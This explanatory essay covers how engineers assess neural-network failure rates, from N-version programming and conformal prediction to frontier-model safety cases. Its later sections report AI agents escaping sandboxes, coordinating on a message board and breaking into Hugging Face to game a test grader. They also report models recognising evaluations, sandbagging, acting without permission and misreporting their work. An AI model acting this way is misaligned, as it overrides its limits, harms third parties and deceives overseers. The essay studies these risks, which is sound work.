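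### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The method works best if the teams make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this with students at two American universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

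The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Many of the shared mistakes involved tricky geometry and arithmetic. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain them.

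Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average single program failed on 702 inputs per million, while an average pair failed together on 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, although independent failures would have made it about 1,900-fold. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other problems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to resume such experiments. However, versions written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes.

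### Errors that separate networks share

Separately trained neural networks may share far more of their errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. If two networks each have an error rate p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

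p² + r · p(1 − p)

If p is 1% and r is 0.6, both networks are wrong on 0.60% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The second network therefore removes only about 40% of the first one's errors.

The researchers also gave the networks different views of the same object, as a simple substitute for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but the system still performed much worse than it would have if the networks' errors were independent. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. These are preliminary results on handwritten characters and tiny pictures, where errors are much more common than would be acceptable in a car. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles and should share fewer errors than two networks fed by cameras, but engineers would have to measure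 how many they share.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The fallback can also take over when an image differs too much from the training data. A runtime monitor scores how unusual the image is, often using the network's internal values, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines such a monitor with a second one that compares several perception models. If one model's output differs from the others, the system leaves it out of the vote. If the whole scene is unusual, the car records the data for later retraining. A separate perception path without AI provides a fallback.

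Engineers have plenty of familiar images to test, so they can choose a threshold at which, for example, 1% of them raise an alarm. The share of unfamiliar images that will get through depends on what the car encounters, so engineers cannot set it in advance. On OpenOOD, a public benchmark, good detectors from 2024 were tested on pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph. They gave the unfamiliar photograph the higher unfamiliarity score in roughly 95% of pairs when its subject was very different from the training classes, but in only about 80% when its subject resembled them. An unusual type of wheelchair is probably closer to the harder case, where the subject resembles the training classes.

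False alarms also limit how sensitive a monitor can be. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) pairs a monitor with a fallback plan that stays available when perception fails. In simulation, the monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the system would have stayed safe without it, and the design had no way to return to normal operation afterwards. When engineers already know about a condition, such as fog, it is simpler to measure it directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five bands by visibility, with the thickest band covering visibility under 60 metres. A car could compare the current band with the range its developers tested.

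### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the developers have 999 labelled images that they did not use in training. For each image, they calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. They take the 990th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. It might output only "pedestrian" for a clear image, but both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for a blurred one.

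The set contains the right label at least 99% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 999 images come from clear days, fog may push far more than 1% of the scores above the threshold, and developers would get no warning from the calculation. They can restore the guarantee by reweighting the old images if they know how much more or less common each kind of image has become. These weights are the same p/q ratios used in importance sampling, and they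 are just as hard to estimate for rare events.

Even without a shift, the 99% guarantee is only an average, so if wheelchair users appear in one image in 1,000, the prediction sets could omit the right label for all of them. A guarantee of 99.99% would also require at least 9,999 labelled images, so conformal prediction still needs a large test set.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification of a network proves that every input in a stated set produces an output with a stated property. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Researchers replaced its very large table of recommended turns with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 hidden units, which are small calculating elements, five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and five outputs, ranging from no action to a strong turn.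 In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a program called Reluplex to prove, for example, that the network never advises taking no action if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for stated ranges of distance and speed. The program also found inputs that violated some of the other properties they tested.

A hidden unit is off when it replaces a negative sum with zero, and on otherwise. For any given combination of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out most of them by calculating bounds on each unit's sum. For example, if a unit's sum is 0.5x − 0.3y + 0.1, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.2 and 0.4, the sum must lie between 0.18 and 0.34. The unit is therefore always on, and the verifier can skip every combination in which it is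 off.

Better bounds and faster hardware now let verifiers handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, if the inputs vary only slightly. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet demonstrated the methods at industrial scale.

The main difficulty in verifying networks that use cameras is writing down the property to prove, and larger verifiers would not remove it. The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. A pedestrian detector has no such description, so researchers usually prove a much narrower property, that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than, say, 1% of its range. This rules out adversarial examples of that size around that photograph.

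Such a proof can hold even when the network's answer is wrong. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, a verifier may be able to prove that it will keep doing so under every small change to the image. The proof also covers very few of the images a car's camera will record. If a person in a black coat moves slightly in front of a white wall, some pixels change from white to black, which is a hundred times the permitted change.

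### The checker needs perception too

*Safe Perception* (2022) notes that an undetected object can lead to dangerous driving even when the decision-making has its own safety measures. Giving the checker its own perception system helps only if that system is reliable. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a checker cannot meet three goals at once: being simple enough to verify, rarely intervening unnecessarily, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a simple lidar checker either brakes for snowflakes or filters them out so crudely that it also ignores thin obstacles. Telling snowflakes from thin obstacles takes a more complicated program, which is harder to verify.

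Their alternative is to make the doer supply evidence. The doer selects lidar points that indicate a clear lane, and the sensor signs its data so that the doer cannot fabricate points. The checker confirms that no point is closer than the stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. The checker is 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved it correct by hand. The part of the doer that filters out snow and prepares the evidence is 2,162 lines. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they made the doer misclassify the cables as snow and leave out those points, the evidence had a gap and the checker did not let the car continue.

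The check still depends on the lidar, and very thin objects can fit between the points. The check also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A more serious limit for city driving is that it covers only the lane ahead, so it would approve a clear lane while a child on the pavement was about to run into the road. The car could slow down for every object near the kerb, but that would include every bin and parked car. To slow down only for the child, the car has to recognise her, and it would normally rely on a neural network to do so.

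## Whether a theory of neural network failure could be built

Engineers need checkers and fallbacks because nobody can calculate when a neural network will fail. Researchers disagree about whether that will ever change.

A complete theory would start from the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and the training procedure. From these it would give the conditions under which the network fails and how often it fails in each. For a pedestrian detector, the answer might be 1 miss in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 500 in fog, worked out before anyone tests the car. The overall rate also depends on how often the car meets each condition:

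failure rate = Σ f_c · p_c

Here f_c is the share of inputs that fall under condition c, and p_c is the probability that the network fails under that condition. This detector misses 1.4 pedestrians in 10,000 if fog makes up 2% of the driving, and 2.9 in 10,000 in a city with fog 10% of the time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly defines the failure probability of a detector in an emergency braking system over randomly arriving images.

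### What generalisation bounds can guarantee

Generalisation theory puts an upper limit on a network's error on new data, using its error on the training data and a measure of how much it had to learn. One common type of limit is the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before looking at the data, the researcher assigns a prior probability to every possible network, written P. Training then produces Q, which can be a single network or a distribution over several. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

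true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / 2n]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If the prior P favours networks with short descriptions, a network that takes b bits to describe has a KL of roughly 0.69b. The bound is therefore tight for a simple network trained on many examples. For a large network it is often vacuous, meaning it allows an error rate no better than guessing.

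Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied a sharper version to language models that label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They froze an existing model of up to 8 billion weights and trained only a small adjustment to it, which they could compress to as little as 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 labelled examples, the formula above adds about 1.1 percentage points to the training error for an 80-bit adjustment. A standard adjustment takes at least 800,000 bits, which would add 96 points. For their most compact adjustments, they guarantee with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model. The billions of frozen weights add nothing to these bounds because they were fixed before the researchers used the data.

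Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, used a different type of bound that applies to ordinary trained networks. They divided the space of images into 200 regions and calculated the bound from the number of training images in each. Their lowest error bound for 30 ImageNet networks was 30.0%, for a network with a test error of 20.3%. With a fixed set of regions, the formula adds the same amount to every network's training error. Another network had a lower test error, 15.9%, but a worse bound, 32.9%, because its training error was higher.

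These limits are far from the 1 miss in 10,000 allowed in the parking example. Even with an 80-bit adjustment and no training errors, the sharper PAC-Bayes formula would need about 730,000 examples to guarantee that rate, while a direct test needs 30,000 new ones. With the bounds, developers don't have to set labelled data aside for testing, but the bounds still start from a measured error rate rather than deriving one from the design.

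They also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training examples, since otherwise the training error is not a random sample of future errors. According to Lamb and colleagues, the guarantee no longer covers the model if the users' prompts or the chatbot's settings change. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) argues that nobody can verify the assumption, even in principle.

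More data from the old conditions would not show whether a network will work in new ones. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves that two systems can behave identically in every condition the data cover, while only one of them meets its requirement in new conditions. Two detectors could therefore give the same answers on every clear-day image, even though one works in fog and the other misses everyone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that any prediction for new conditions needs an assumption about how they relate to the old ones. The two detectors would have different weights, though, so a theory of how training determines the weights might make it possible to tell them apart.

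### Which patterns a network learns first

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call such a theory "learning mechanics". One of their main examples is the deep linear network, which has several layers but leaves out the non-linear step between them. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for how these networks learn, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights. The network learns each pattern separately. If s is the strength of the link between a pattern and the right answers, and a is how much of it a two-layer network has learned, then in suitable units of time

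da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning starts slowly, speeds up and levels off when a reaches s. Starting from a = 0.001, the network takes 3.5 units of time to learn half of a pattern with strength 1, and 23 units for one with strength 0.1. Experiments with deep linear networks match the predicted curves, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones.

This suggests one way for a detector to fail. If very few training images show wheelchair users, the pattern that identifies them is weak, and training may end before the network has learned it. But the equation applies to linear networks, and the developers of a real detector have no equivalent for calculating how long they would have to train.

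Theorists have also made a successful prediction about much more realistic networks. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and the best value normally falls as a network gets wider. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that internal features keep changing during training. Under this scaling, the best base learning rate should stay nearly the same at every sufficiently large width. Greg Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Developers can now find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one, much as engineers apply a crack-growth measurement from a small specimen to a wing.

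A good learning rate improves training, but it doesn't show which inputs the trained network will get wrong. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict even the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the architecture.

### When a shortcut wins

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with which of several possible solutions a network learns. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, a measure of a solution's effective complexity. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), λ is half the number of parameters in a regular statistical model. That rule fails for neural networks, where many different settings of the weights produce the same function. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

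n × (average loss) + λ ln n

If snow gives the right answer 95% of the time, the network that identified bears by the snow behind them has an average loss of about 0.2 per photograph. Suppose recognising the animal itself removes this loss but has a learning coefficient 40 higher. The shortcut then has the lower total up to about 1,500 photographs, after which recognising the animal does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes sharp switches of this kind and derives formulas for λ in small networks with one hidden layer.

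A developer who could calculate λ for both solutions would know how many photographs are needed to make the shortcut less likely than the other solution. This would be close to a failure model, but the developer would first have to know that the shortcut exists. Another limitation is that the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while real training adjusts the weights step by step and may settle on a different solution.

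*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested an Arrhenius-style formula for the rate of such switches, similar to the one engineers use for oven tests. One test used grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. All the experiments used toy models. Some results matched known scaling laws, and others departed from the theory.

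### A failure traced to a few neurons

Interpretability researchers look for the cause of a network's behaviour inside the trained network, much as engineers cut open a failed part. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They studied a failure in which some language models, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually drift into unrelated text that sometimes includes material from their training data.

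A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, a mechanism called attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Models normally attend heavily to the first token, which seems to help them write fluently. In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the first layer identifies this token indirectly. Its attention favours tokens that differ from the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself, which marks it as first. One or two neurons in a later step then greatly amplify the mark.

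In a long run of one repeated word, almost every earlier token is the same as the current one, so the first layer marks each repeated word as if it came first. Yona and colleagues proved that as the run grows, the model's internal representation of the last word gets closer to its representation of that word on its own. When they switched off the amplifying neurons, the abnormal signals shrank. In the four models they compared, it took 450 to 4,000 repetitions to trigger the effect.

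They also used the explanation to find new inputs that trigger the same mechanism. In LLaMA-2, different parts of the first layer handle different groups of tokens, so different tokens from one group should have the same effect as repeated tokens. The fragments "Sch Com" and the words "elements description" both produced the abnormal signal without any repetition, so a filter for repeated words would have missed them.

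To repair the model, the researchers held the amplifying neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. In their example, the patched model kept repeating the word correctly. Across three models, scores on five standard benchmarks changed by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points.

This is a success because one mechanism explained a known failure, predicted new triggers and suggested a repair. It was incomplete, though, because some words never trigger the effect, the first layer worked this way only in LLaMA-2, and the researchers did not measure how often their new inputs make a model fail. They also started from a failure that others had already found. To use the method for safety assurance, engineers would need to find such mechanisms before they cause failures, and then estimate how often users would trigger them.

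### Fragile features

Adversarial examples are a much larger class of failures, and researchers have tried to explain all of them at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely on patterns that are useful but fragile. Such a pattern helps a network tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but people don't notice it, and a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

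To test this, they altered photographs slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it still classified many unaltered photographs correctly. The faint changes must therefore have contained information that is useful for recognising real cats and dogs. This also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data.

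Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose instead that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 1,000 numbers might represent 10,000 features as directions, which cannot all be at right angles to one another. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small effects. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was fooled, and training against attacks changed the amount of superposition. In a real image classifier, they report only the second effect, so the evidence that superposition causes the weakness is weaker there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial attacks.

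Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If the cause is fragile patterns in the data, a larger network could still learn them. If it is superposition, giving each feature more room might help. Gorton and Lewis write that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism.

### Can a theory of the network be enough?

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning comparable to physics. They point out that researchers already know the exact equations of training and can record every weight at every step, which is rarely possible in other complex systems. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by saying that today's networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They also want the theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety.

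But the theory they describe is mainly about averages. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and broad statistics to fine detail. As with scaling laws, rare failures would barely show in such statistics, so the theory could meet these aims and still be of little use for predicting such failures.

Other researchers think that studying the network alone cannot be enough. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that any workable safety argument has to rest on both the network and an outer system that can veto its decisions. *When Openness Fails* (2025) applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a property of a whole system and how its parts interact. Similarly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) holds that nobody can assess an AI system's safety without considering where and how people use it.

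*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives this position a formula. For a model that meets both normal periods and crises, the rise in error after release is

(crisis share in use − crisis share in training) × (error in crises − error in normal periods)

In the fog example, likewise, multiplying the increase in fog from 2% to 10% by the difference between the two miss rates gives the extra 1.5 misses per 10,000. Knowing how the model behaves in a crisis was little help without knowing how often crises would occur. When the researchers used the share of crises that actually followed, a penalty based on this formula had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured rise in error. When they estimated the share from past data, the correlation was only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

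This is strong evidence that a theory of the network cannot give a failure rate by itself. The Paris law cannot either. Engineers still have to measure the loads on a part, because no theory of metal predicts how pilots will fly. The greater difficulty for neural networks is that nobody has found a summary of a road scene that predicts network failure the way the stress range predicts crack growth.

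This research does not prove that such a summary is impossible. Simon and colleagues include a theory of natural data among ten open problems that they expect the field to solve in the next decade, which seems optimistic when researchers cannot yet derive even scaling exponents from theory. With such a theory, developers could calculate miss rates for known conditions and record how often cars meet them. They would still not know how often cars will meet a condition that has never occurred, such as a new type of vehicle going on sale next year.

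## What developers of general-purpose AI use instead of failure rates

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which does a single task, a general-purpose language model may draft letters, answer medical questions and write software. Companies increasingly run such models as agents that work for hours without supervision. The developers of these systems have no failure model either, and much of what carmakers use instead depends on features of driving that have no equivalent in general-purpose AI.

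### What driving has and language models lack

The developer of a language model can't write down an operational design domain as a carmaker can, because users decide what to ask. The closest equivalent is the set of instructions, permissions and filters around the model, which can greatly affect how often it fails. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assigned task during a hacking test. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate in the bare research set-up. A failure rate therefore applies only to the model and set-up in which it was measured, and customers keep building new set-ups.

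Exposure is also hard to count. Waymo divides crashes by miles, but a developer of general-purpose AI could divide failures by conversations, words or hours of work, and the resulting rates could be very different. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something forbidden at each step. It would do so in about 1 in 10,000 ten-step tasks, but in about 1 in 20 tasks of 5,000 steps. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to misbehave the longer they worked on a problem, so a rate per task means little unless the tasks are equally long.

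Robotaxis can be compared with human drivers because police have recorded crashes for decades. Developers of language models can make similar comparisons for some uses, such as reading medical scans. But they have no human benchmark for a thousand copies of a model that can exchange messages in seconds, because no human workforce is comparable.

Developers can count frequent failures, such as wrong answers, but the harms they worry about most are too rare to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as Californian law defines them and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the cut-off as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If society tolerated one such event per century, the usual rule would require 300 years without one, but developers replace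 their models within months. The researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, also worries about problems that are rare enough for tests to miss but common enough to occur in use.

Finally, few people try to make a robotaxi crash, but some users of language models spend days looking for wording that gets past a refusal, then publish it. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard people try, and it can rise suddenly. One response is to vary the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

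### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a crack, which grows at the same rate whether or not an engineer is watching it, a language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts, warns that models now recognise tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

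Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see one failure in 10,000 tests. Thirty thousand clean tests would normally support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, but here the true rate could be ten times higher. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave it out, and the developer would lose one of the few ways to tell whether the model had noticed the test.

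### Capability thresholds

Developers usually start by asking whether a model could cause a given catastrophe. A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level could make known routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The framework gives no numerical standard for "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

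To test for a capability, evaluators choose a harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and work out which tasks an attacker would have to complete. They then give the model simpler versions of those tasks. If it fails even these, the developer can argue that it could not carry out the attack even if it were inclined to. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI institute, accepts such arguments for severe risks as long as models lack the necessary abilities.

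This argument is the closest developers get to a physical limit, because it doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves. But it assumes that the tests bring out everything the model can do, and it stops working once the model improves enough. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this in September.

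A developer can also change its thresholds. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a change in Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold was whether a model could significantly help people who want to build one. The new threshold is harder to reach because it requires that the model substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

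### What "very low" risk rests on

Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has to assess how likely it is to do harm. An alignment assessment tests whether a model does what its developer and users intend, for example whether it deceives them or exceeds its permissions. Anthropic publishes its conclusions in system cards, which report on a model's tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on an earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk", because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also bases its overall conclusion on a comparison with a more capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports "very low alignment risk" too, but a higher risk than for previous Sonnet models.

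| Source | Wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Does not advance the capability frontier | Tests on weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and comparison with Anthropic's most capable model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | "Very low" alignment risk, but higher than before | Tests, and comparison with earlier Sonnet models |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | No new concerns relative to a "very low" risk model | Comparison with Claude Fable 5 |
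| OpenAI, preparedness | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Judgement of an internal group and company leaders |
| OpenAI, governance | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | A definition of severity that includes no probability |

Anthropic's comparisons resemble GAMAB, the "globally at least as good" rule that carmakers can use. The rule works well if the existing system has a long record, but Anthropic had published its assessment of Fable 5 only about six weeks before its assessment of Opus 5. Uncertainty also accumulates with each comparison. If an assessor is 95% sure at each release that the new model is no riskier than the last, five releases can leave as little as 75% confidence that the fifth is no riskier than the original. And if the risk rose by half with each release, it would be about 7.6 times the original after five, while the rating might still be "very low".

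Developers can still decide whether to release a model by comparing it with its predecessor, without estimating the probability of catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission.

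The tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added a monitor. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged everything the new safeguards missed to be minor. In SOTIF terms, this moved some scenarios from unknown to known, but the replay did not measure how many unknown ones remain.

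### Safety cases for models

Developers have started to combine these pieces of evidence in safety cases like those for cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, by which it means that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The developer still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

Early attempts show how much the safety argument changes when a model is too capable for developers to claim simply that it can't cause a catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, underperform on purpose in tests and undermine monitoring. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a sketch from the same year, covers models that secretly pursue goals of their own, but acknowledges that it lacks crucial details that a strong case would need. In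 *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, also find limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed. They want these researchers to learn more from older industries.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

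Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should remove flawed training tasks, penalise cheating, keep records that nobody can alter and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. Like DO-178C's objectives for flight software, the guidelines prescribe careful work instead of requiring a measured failure rate. The case for DO-178C's approach is somewhat stronger, because flight software had decades of good service behind it. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, although a model can still do harm after release.

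### The Hugging Face incident

A break-in in July 2026 tested this kind of assurance. To find out how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products and relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and OpenAI had tested and validated the set-up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a shared service and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for help with the test.

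OpenAI had warnings before it discovered the break-in. Agents first left messages for one another in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI discovered the break-in only after an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage adds that the company blamed its alignment work as much as its security.

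The investigation also found something close to a triggering condition. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A reviewer could have listed impossible tasks as a hazard beforehand, because training had rewarded agents for finding ways around obstacles.

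Many agents carried on even after they had the right answer. They had read the published description of the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Here, reasoning about the test made the agents behave worse, which is a different problem from a model behaving well because it recognises a test.

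The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour independently. METR's August 2026 report counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Its reviewers thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the weeks when the company could have stopped the agents sooner, so outsiders still rely on OpenAI's account of those weeks.

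### What changed afterwards

OpenAI was already using other models to monitor agents' chain of thought in many training runs, but not in these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company no longer relies on sandboxes alone and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

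OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July records. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test because engineers had already studied the incident. Better evidence came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a different gap. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had clearly improved, but the isolation had failed again. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

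In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single cause could undermine the last three claims. If a model could hide its reasoning, the tests might not provoke subversion, staff might not notice it in use, and monitors might not detect it.

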